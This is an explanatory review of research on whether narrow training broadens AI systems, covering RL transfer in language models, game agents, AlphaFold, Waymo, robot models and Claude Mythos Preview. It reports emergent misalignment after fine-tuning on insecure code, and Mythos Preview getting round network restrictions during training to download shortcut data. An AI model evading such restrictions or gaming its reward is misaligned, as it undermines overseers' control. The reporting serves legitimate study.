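
In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied the same question in two families of models. They used the same RL procedure to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. They then gave both models four maths tests and 14 others. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

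| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
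| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Outside maths, Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models moved in opposite directions on more than half of these tests, though some of the changes were tiny. A developer cannot predict whether a model will get better or worse at planning if all they know is that it was trained on these problems.

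The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen model had only been pre-trained, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and answer questions. Almost any further training might teach Qwen to answer in the way a test requires. Maths training raised Qwen's score on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, from 11.8 to 53.6, and it is unlikely that the model learned to read from maths problems. But learning how to answer test questions can't explain all the changes, since Qwen also got worse at using tools and following instructions.

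One of Qwen's failures with tools shows how this can happen. A prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, and the base model correctly made a single call to the right tool. The trained model made the same call, but then wrote a request for the tool's output, made up further steps of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. It had apparently learned to keep writing after it should have stopped, which does no harm in a maths problem but ruins a task with a strict format.

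Other losses look more like errors of judgment. Qwen had to say whether an answer contained false information. The answer named *First for Women* as the older of two magazines, although the background text dated the other, *Arthur's Magazine*, to the 1840s. The base model spotted the mistake, but the trained model accepted it. Maths training also lowered Qwen's score from 74.0 to 66.3 on a test of when to refuse requests, so a developer may lose safety behaviour while improving an unrelated skill.

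Supervised fine-tuning did more damage here too. After learning from 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths and Qwen on ten. Both models scored 0.0 on the Science test. Yet the same Qwen model rose from 42.4 to 56.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so it can hardly have lost all its knowledge of science. A zero like this probably means that the model stopped answering in the format the grader required, which makes it useless for the task as it stands, though its knowledge may be intact.

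Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the maths problems plus 5,000 programming problems. As one would expect, it scored higher on CodeContests than the copy trained on maths alone (30.2 against 23.6), but it also scored higher on the AIME 2024 maths competition (46.2 against 33.1). Michaud and colleagues similarly found that a wider set of tasks can make a narrow skill easier to learn, though they used a much less realistic task. But the added problems didn't stop the forgetting, and the score for following instructions fell a little further, to 56.7.

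### Solving problems more often, and solving more problems

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves those it could already solve some of the time. Researchers separate the two by letting the model try each problem many times. Pass@$N$ is the share of problems that it solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If its chance of solving problem $x$ in one attempt is $R(x)$, then

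$$\text{Pass@}N = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1 - R(x))^N\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the problems in the test. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail at the first try, but it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, and Pass@1024 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all, which researchers call its coverage.

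If maths training gives a model new abilities in other domains, its coverage in those domains should grow. The next table shows Qwen's results before and after RL on the maths problems.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
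| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

Pass@1 rose on every test, while coverage grew clearly on two and shrank on three. The strongest evidence for transfer comes from BoxNet, a set of puzzles about planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The maths training included no such puzzles. Qwen's coverage rose by half, and Gemma's nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%, even though its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one puzzle, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before the training and succeeded in 749 afterwards.

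The measured shrinkage is weak evidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the drop comes from two of them. The base model solved one three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved neither. Cheng and colleagues calculate that chance alone could easily produce such a difference, and the same goes for the rise on AIME 2025. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a model that varies its guesses will eventually pick the right answer to every question, and a score of 100% is little evidence of what it knows.

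BoxNet has 100 puzzles and a much bigger change, so it's the better evidence that training in maths can extend what a model manages to do elsewhere. It doesn't show whether the model learned something new or began to use something it already had.

### Choosing among strategies a model already has

Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before training, and another 16 after it. They had a language model group the answers by strategy, ignoring differences in notation or arithmetic. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 answers.

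About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This could be a sign of new abilities, but 16 answers are too few to rule out that the base model occasionally uses these strategies too.

Their theory explains transfer and forgetting without any new strategies. It treats an answer as two steps, in which the model first picks a strategy from a fixed stock and then carries it out. During RL, each training problem strengthens every strategy that solves it. The effect spreads to a new task in proportion to how similar the model's internal description of that task is to its description of the training problem. For the new task $x'$, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of strategies that end up with the most support from training, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of strategies that solve the task. If $\pi_0$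 is the base model's probability of picking a strategy, the trained model picks one that works with probability

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\mathcal{M} \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M} \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')}$$

Training discards every strategy outside $\mathcal{S}$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose that on the new task the base model uses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and that only B works. Before training, it succeeds 30% of the time if it carries out B without mistakes.

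If the maths problems favour A and B, the model drops C, and its chance of picking B rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375. Only B works on the other task, so the model has improved at a task it never trained on. If the maths problems favour A and C instead, the model drops B. Its chance of success on the other task then falls from 0.3 to zero, so more attempts won't help.

The example also shows why training on the same problems can change two models in opposite directions. Gemma may start with different probabilities for the three strategies, and it may represent the new task in a way that makes it resemble different maths problems. Either difference would change the result.

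Under this explanation, supervised fine-tuning is riskier because it strengthens only the strategies that the teacher demonstrates. Suppose strategies A and B both solve the maths problems, but the teacher always uses A. RL would keep both and raise success on the new task to 0.375, while supervised fine-tuning would keep only A and reduce success to zero. If the teacher always used B, supervised fine-tuning would do better than RL. The Qwen model may have declined less than Gemma because the Qwen model's teacher was another Qwen model that used similar strategies.

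Coverage can grow in the same way. A model that finds a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes that strategy ten times as common, the chance rises to 64%. Someone who looked only at the 1,024 attempts might conclude that the model had learned to solve a new kind of problem.

The formula describes training that runs until nothing more changes, under simplifying assumptions. In practice, training stops long before that, so strategies become rarer but don't disappear. The theory also can't be used to determine whether RL ever creates strategies, because it assumes a fixed set from the start. For sub-claim (a), it shows that scores can rise across many domains even if training adds no ability. This kind of breadth depends on what the model learned in pre-training, when somebody chose to give it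 broad data.

### How far the gains reach

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found less transfer than either study above. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 maths problems. The models improved on maths tests ranging from school exercises to competitions, but their programming and science scores barely changed. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles, and Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training in maths may have interfered with other kinds of reasoning. They used only one test for each domain outside maths, with at most 200 questions, so they could have missed small effects. But their result counts against the idea that transfer appears by itself once models are big enough.

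Some of the disagreement may come from what the model had learned before the experiment. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model, with RL in one of four domains: maths, science, logic or puzzles. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by about 20 percentage points whichever domain it was trained in. Training in other domains improved its performance somewhat on science but hardly at all on logic and puzzles, which improved mainly through direct training.

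If logic training improves maths about as much as maths training does, the model is probably not learning maths from the content of the logic problems. More likely, it learned the maths in pre-training, and almost any RL on reasoning would have brought it out. Logic puzzles may be rarer than maths in ordinary text, so pre-training would leave less puzzle-solving ability for RL to bring out.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports similar results for programming. The experimenters trained a model on maths questions or on questions from the web, with almost no programming in either set, and compared it with one trained on chat prompts. Scores on the programming test HumanEval rose by 24.4, 25.7 and 23.8 points. The training improved more than the form of the answers, since reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. The HumanEval gains conflict with the marginal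 ones that Tan and colleagues found, possibly because the models or prompts differed.

Models that have already had this kind of training should then gain less. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Further RL on maths raised its science score from 57.2 to 61.8, but its programming scores rose by only about one point and its tool-calling score fell slightly. RL on programming raised its score on one year's AIME maths exam and lowered it on another's. *ROSS* (2026) tested a different method on a larger Qwen model that had already been through RL in programming. More training on programming barely changed its average on three maths tests, from 74.19 to 75.03.

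A related experiment shows that a model can learn skills outside the subject of its training questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes a form of distillation in which a small "student" model writes its own answers and a stronger "teacher" model corrects them. The students generally got better at maths even when every question was about programming or science. The maths ability came from the teacher, so developers can pass it on to a student even with a data set that contains no maths questions.

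#### Agents and larger models

Much of the recent work trains agents and uses far larger models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved on all six programming benchmarks they tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks include system administration, security and scientific computing, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. It also completed 5 of 20 projects designed to take hours, up from one before training, though none of the training tasks were on that scale.

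Mehta and colleagues measured those gains only in programming and related computer work, but their explanation bears on wider transfer. On one benchmark, the original model's median failed attempt still passed 86% of the checks on the requested work. The model tended to overlook a requirement or to test only the cases its program already handled. After training, it checked its work against the whole request. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to finish work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

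Habits like these could help well outside programming. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work with no software tasks, and the model's score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The group works for Surge AI, which sells training tasks to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that its tasks bring wide benefits.

Two model developers give conflicting accounts of whether training a model in programming improves its other work. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that RL on about 120,000 programming environments also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek found that RL limited to programming and web search did not improve its model on three benchmarks of software tool use, but RL on a varied set of artificial agent tasks did. DeepSeek's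 result counts against sub-claim (a), because using tools is much closer to programming than most of the jobs a general system would have to do.

Smaller experiments also show that similar tasks may not help each other. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained in one simulated environment usually improved a little in others, but much less than in their own. One exception was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on BabyAI, a game of following simple instructions in a grid of rooms. Its score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), learning to write short, self-contained programs did not help agents much with fixing bugs in a large codebase. Learning to write documentation for such a codebase helped more, apparently because the agent had to find its way around the files.

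How similar two tasks are thus depends on the steps they require as well as their subject. This makes transfer hard to predict from the name of a domain, and it fits the theory of Cheng and colleagues, in which training on one task helps another only if the same strategy works for both.

### Earlier measurements of transfer between text and code

Before RL became a usual part of training language models, researchers studied transfer mostly by changing the data for pre-training. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a model gains from reading English before it learns to write Python, a programming language. They expressed the benefit as an amount of Python:

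$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, in characters, and $N$ is the model's number of parameters. $D_T$ is the extra Python a model of the same size would need to do equally well without pre-training on English text. For this pre-training, the estimates were $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, the formula gives $D_T$ as about 250 million characters, so pre-training on English helps as much as adding 250 times the Python the developer has. Pre-training on a closer subject gives more transfer. If half of the pre-training data is code in other programming languages, $k$ becomes $2.1 \times 10^5$, $\alpha$ becomes 0.096, and $D_T$ rises to about 870 million characters.

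Since $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, making the model ten times larger increases the transfer about as much as having a hundred times more Python. Larger models therefore benefit more from what they have already learned. The law holds only when Python is scarce, because a developer with enough of it gains little from the English. It also measures only how much pre-training helps with a skill that the developer then teaches. This is good evidence that broad pre-training reduces the data needed for later specialisation, but only weak evidence that a model will acquire the later skill without being trained on it.

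Transfer also runs in the other direction, from code to ordinary language. Developers had suspected for some years that models reason better if their pre-training includes code, perhaps because a program sets out its steps in order. Aryabumi and colleagues tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training on text alone, adding code produced relative gains of up to 8.2% in natural-language reasoning and up to 4.2% in general knowledge. Programming performance improved twelvefold, so the domain that supplied the data gained far more than the others.

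### Wide changes in behaviour without new abilities

Narrow training can also change a model's general behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives the user code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

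The model learned nothing about enslaving people from the examples, and it could have written such sentences before. Training seems to have changed which of its possible characters the model adopted. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The code was as flawed as before, so the effect must have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A developer who checked only the model's code would have found that it was insecure, but missed the change in its answers to people who weren't asking for code.

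## Whether systems built for games, biology, driving and robots have widened

The experiments on language models all began with a system that someone had already made broad. Systems built for a single job are a better place to look for unplanned breadth, and some now have several generations of successors.

To judge whether these systems have widened, one has to distinguish the training method from the trained system. DeepMind's AlphaZero method can learn chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but no single AlphaZero network plays all three.

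### One method for many games

IBM's engineers wrote much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, so its method was nearly as specific to chess as the program itself. AlphaGo learned from records of human games of Go and then from playing against itself. In 2017, AlphaZero needed no human games. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi or Go and trained a separate network for each game.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules as well. Their program, MuZero, plans its moves with three functions that it learns from play:

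$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

In MuZero, the function $h$ turns everything observed so far, $o_1$ to $o_t$, into an internal state $s^0$. For each imagined move $a^k$, $g$ predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and the next internal state $s^k$. From any state, $f$ predicts which moves are promising ($p^k$) and how well the game will turn out ($v^k$). Before each real move, MuZero uses these functions to look ahead, running 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. Training adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions better match the results of the search and what later happened in the game.

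MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games. The method had clearly widened, and DeepMind later used a method related to AlphaZero's to prove theorems. In Chollet's terms, each step from Deep Blue to MuZero reduced the priors that developers had to supply, but the experience required remained enormous. MuZero's standard Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, over ten years of play at 60 frames a second.

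MuZero's trained networks didn't widen at all. DeepMind built each one for a single game and gave it no other data, so MuZero meets the first two conditions for a test of the strong claim. The third condition, a measurement outside the task, is harder to meet, because a network whose only output is a move on a Go board can't play chess or answer a question, whatever it has learned. A network built this way will only play Go, which is evidence against the strong claim but weaker evidence about whether the network contains anything of wider use. MuZero's design gives some reason to doubt that it does, because its internal state only has to hold what helps to predict rewards, good moves and results, not enough information to redraw the board.

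### Agents trained in many worlds

DeepMind has also built single networks that play many games. Gato (2022) learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, DeepMind fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each. Gato's earlier training helped with some, but not with the Atari game Boxing. A later agent, AdA (2023), practised on a vast number of generated tasks in one simulated world. On new tasks in that world, it improved over a few attempts about as fast as people did.

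A game with its own graphics, menus and rules is a harder test. DeepMind's SIMA Team reports two such tests in *SIMA 2* (2025). The system plays from the screen image using a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's foundation model, mostly on recordings of people playing, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Training used seven commercial games and three research simulations. The team held out Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, for the tests.

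An earlier agent, SIMA 1, had also learned from many games but did not contain Gemini. It completed two of 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26 of them, and its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both Minecraft and ASKA. SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before, but Gemini already knew about the game because so much has been written about it online. ASKA came out only in 2024, so Gemini had probably seen much less about it.

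Without training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2's ability in unfamiliar games therefore seems to need both broad pre-training and practice in several games. The comparison with SIMA 1 doesn't show exactly how much each contributed, because SIMA 2 also had more kinds of training. Some abilities came from Gemini without any effort by the SIMA Team. For example, SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its game recordings had instructions only in English.

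People with no experience of the two games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes from this that SIMA 2 performs close to the level of a person playing a game for the first time. But the team counted only first attempts, because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. By Chollet's measure, how people and SIMA 2 compare on those next few tasks matters more.

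The training on games also made Gemini worse at other tasks, even though the SIMA Team mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to prevent this. After both stages of training, its score had fallen by 8.4% on a programming test, 15.4% on the AIME maths exam and 19.5% on difficult science questions. The team calls these losses modest, and they are much smaller than the worst losses from training on maths, but a developer who needed a scientific assistant would notice them.

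Gato, AdA and SIMA 2 don't meet the first two conditions, because DeepMind wanted general agents and chose varied training to get them. Their success in new worlds shows how to build general systems, but not whether narrow systems become general when their developers don't intend it.

### From protein shapes to drug design

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on single protein chains. But after the company released the code in 2021, outside researchers found that it could often correctly predict how two proteins fit together if they joined the proteins' sequences with a long artificial linker and entered them as one chain.

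This is the best case of unplanned breadth among the systems in this section, and it meets all three conditions. The contacts between two proteins depend on much the same chemistry as the contacts within one, so a network that had learned about folding had already learned a good deal about binding. But the new task was about as close to the old one as possible. DeepMind soon trained a version for groups of proteins, which did better than the linker trick.

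Later extensions were deliberate. DeepMind and its drug-design sister company, Isomorphic Labs, released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and its developers redesigned it and trained it on structures containing all of these. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a successor, IsoDDE. Besides predicting structures, it estimates how strongly a potential drug will bind to its target and finds pockets on a protein where a drug could attach.

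Isomorphic Labs says that knowing the structure of molecules was not enough to design drugs on a computer. Its own drug designers use IsoDDE every day, so the company knew which predictions they lacked. This resembles sub-claim (c), in which the users of a narrow product need it to do more, except that here the developer and the user are the same company. IsoDDE also involves some combination of the kind in sub-claim (d), since a company press release, AAP's *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*, describes it as several models that work together.

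A system can also become more general by getting better at unfamiliar cases of the tasks it already does. AlphaFold 3 was less accurate on structures unlike those in its training data, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding new drugs. IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a benchmark designed to measure this weakness, and it produced high-quality predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets 2.3 times as often. Both figures come from the company that developed IsoDDE. The system is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that scientists developing open alternatives have to guess how to match it.

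Over about six years, the AlphaFold line grew from predicting the shapes of single proteins to addressing several of the main problems in drug design. Developers chose and trained for every extension except the linker trick, so the later systems fail the second condition. They still only make predictions about molecules.

### What driverless cars take from general models

Ngo expected training on driving alone to work well because most car journeys resemble millions of earlier ones. But drivers occasionally face situations that hardly any car has recorded, and Ngo's argument for general ability applies to those.

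Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now uses a general model for some of these rare cases. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that interpret the road. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and supports fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and which Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane beside it may be physically clear, and a system that checks only for free space might drive on. The vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

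Waymo was already working along these lines in 2024 with EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that planned a car's path directly from sensor data (Waymo, 2024). In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk about this work, Vanhoucke said that foundation models are also useful because they help a car interpret human behaviour. Michaud and colleagues are probably still right that a car can learn to drive without a broad collection of text, but Waymo's choice suggests that such a collection helps with the rare situations that remain. An example like the burning vehicle can't show how much safer it makes the cars.

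General models can also help driving software prepare for rare events before a car goes on the road. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model, a system that generates realistic driving scenes for its software to practise in. It can continue a recording of a real event with artificial camera and lidar data, for example of a car coming the wrong way. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo based the model on Genie 3, DeepMind's general-purpose generator of virtual worlds, and that it can simulate scenes such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

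This use of a general model weakens Ngo's argument for general ability in the car itself. If developers can generate as many examples of a rare event as they like, they can train the car's system on it. Using a general model in the laboratory may therefore allow the car's own system to stay narrow, provided that the simulated events are realistic enough.

Waymo meets the first condition because it has kept its aim narrow. Waymo (2024) described its purpose as creating "models specifically applicable to the driving context". It fails the second because Google had already made Gemini broad. The vision-language component may retain abilities unrelated to driving, as SIMA 2 retained most of Gemini's ability in maths, but it has little opportunity to use them. *ML at Waymo*, by Waymo's head of machine-learning platforms (Tsui, 2026), includes a diagram that shows text among the component's outputs.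 A final component then turns those outputs into driving actions and predictions about other road users.

Waymo's taxi service has widened more than the system that drives its cars. Since August 2026, passengers in Waymo's newest vehicles have been able to ask Gemini to adjust the air conditioning or explain the history of a monument outside. But Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) states that this assistant operates "entirely independently" of the driving system. The company added a second system to the cabin, which a passenger could mistake for the driving system having learned to talk about history.

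### Robots that learn from other robots

Developers long trained most robot controllers for one machine and a few tasks. In 2023 a large group of laboratories started Open X-Embodiment, a project that pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot to test whether robots could learn from each other's data. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's original method. A larger model was about three times as good as its predecessor at skills that only other robots had demonstrated.

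The start-up Physical Intelligence has taken this much further. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model that controls several kinds of robot. They began with Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, and added a smaller network that produces movements. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

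$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next short sequence of movements, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently observed, and $C_t$ is the context. In earlier models the context was little more than an instruction such as "clean the kitchen". Ai and colleagues added the current step, the speed and quality of the recording, any mistakes in it, and sometimes a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These labels let the model learn from clumsy or failed attempts without imitating them, because the user can later ask for the highest quality and no mistakes.

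Their most impressive result involved folding T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. They had collected laundry data only on smaller, lighter arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never used them to fold a shirt, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators were working through an awkward machine, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folds shirts as well as a person does by hand. The model also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, whereas the people who recorded the original data had often tilted the gripper.

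In Ai and colleagues' experiments, success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data and were 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The new tasks included scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones. Longer new tasks were too hard for the model to do from a single request. It could load a sweet potato into an air fryer only when a person talked it through each step, or after the researchers had used such coaching to train another model to give the instructions.

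How new these tasks were is open to dispute. Ai and colleagues found that their data included two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public collection. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in one of the public recordings a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Physical Intelligence considers the recordings quite different from what its robot did, and says that recombining familiar pieces is the ability it was looking for. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much varied data it is hard to establish what the model has never seen. This objection applies less to the shirt result, because they knew which robots had recorded the folding.

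#### Where the robots' breadth came from

Ai and colleagues also tested whether variety in the data was responsible for success on new tasks. They trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks, while the second kept most of its ability.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has reported a similar dependence on data. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not been in before, doing chores such as folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Both numbers come from the company, but the gap is so large that the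 extra data very probably made a difference.

These robots do not meet the first two conditions for testing the strong claim. Their makers collected varied data because they wanted general robots, and they say so. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* gives its goal as "general, useful robotics", and ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) quotes the company's slogan for its July 2026 model, "One brain. For any robot."

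The results for that model are uneven. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a humanoid robot controlled by it succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but in only 36% at screwing one in. It picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. Screwing in a bulb is harder for people too, because the threads have to line up, but few people who can unscrew a bulb would fail so often at screwing one in. A pair of arms with simple grippers succeeded 89.6% of the time on precise insertion tasks, so the model's skill also depends on which body it controls.

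DeepMind has since announced a successor, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as more dexterous and reliable. For now, a general robot model usually needs some specialised training before a customer can depend on it. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the smallest Gemini Robotics 2 model can adapt to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the company's general model for each application.

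## Whether new abilities arrive unasked or are trained in one by one

The most capable language models start out broad, but their individual abilities can still show whether systems become more general regardless of what their developers intend. If a model gets good at something its developer did not train it to do, or deliberately left out of its training, then developers don't fully control how broad their systems become. If every new ability instead follows training aimed at it, developers are adding breadth one ability at a time.

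### Where Mythos Preview's security skills came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at computer security. It could find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and develop exploits (programs that use those flaws). At first the company gave it only to selected partners, so they could repair important software before such models became common.

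*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic's own staff. They had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also tested the models on a large collection of open-source programs and graded the results on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten programs.

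The UK's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement in its independent tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, and did so in three of its ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended one.

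Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and that the capabilities followed from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They argue that the same improvements make a model better at both repairing software flaws and exploiting them. This is plausible, because both tasks require understanding what a program actually does rather than what its author intended.

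However, because of the word "explicitly", Anthropic's statement seems to rule out a training programme aimed at exploits but not practice at closely related work, such as repairing flaws or doing programming exercises that touched on security. Anthropic does not publish a list of its training tasks. The model's pre-training data also very probably included a lot of public writing about security.

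The main rival explanation is that Anthropic did give the model a lot of RL on security tasks. These tasks suit RL very well because a program can check whether an exploit works, and there is an almost unlimited supply of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already trained its models heavily on programming, so it would have needed little new equipment. The model's gains were also largest in security, as one would expect if the training had concentrated on it, but intensive training in programming might produce the same pattern because the skills overlap so much. There is no public evidence that the security training took place, and it would be hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote.

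A model might also practise a skill that nobody assigned it. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview sometimes got round network restrictions during training and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut to its assigned task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of training episodes. Anthropic hasn't published the number of episodes, but if there were 100 million, the model would have succeeded about 10,000 times. Any success that earned a reward would have made similar behaviour more likely. The model may have repeated a few simple tricks, in which case it learned little from them. But if this practice contributed to its skills, those skills were both trained and unintended. People arguing over Anthropic's wording tend to overlook this possibility.

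#### How large the jump was

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

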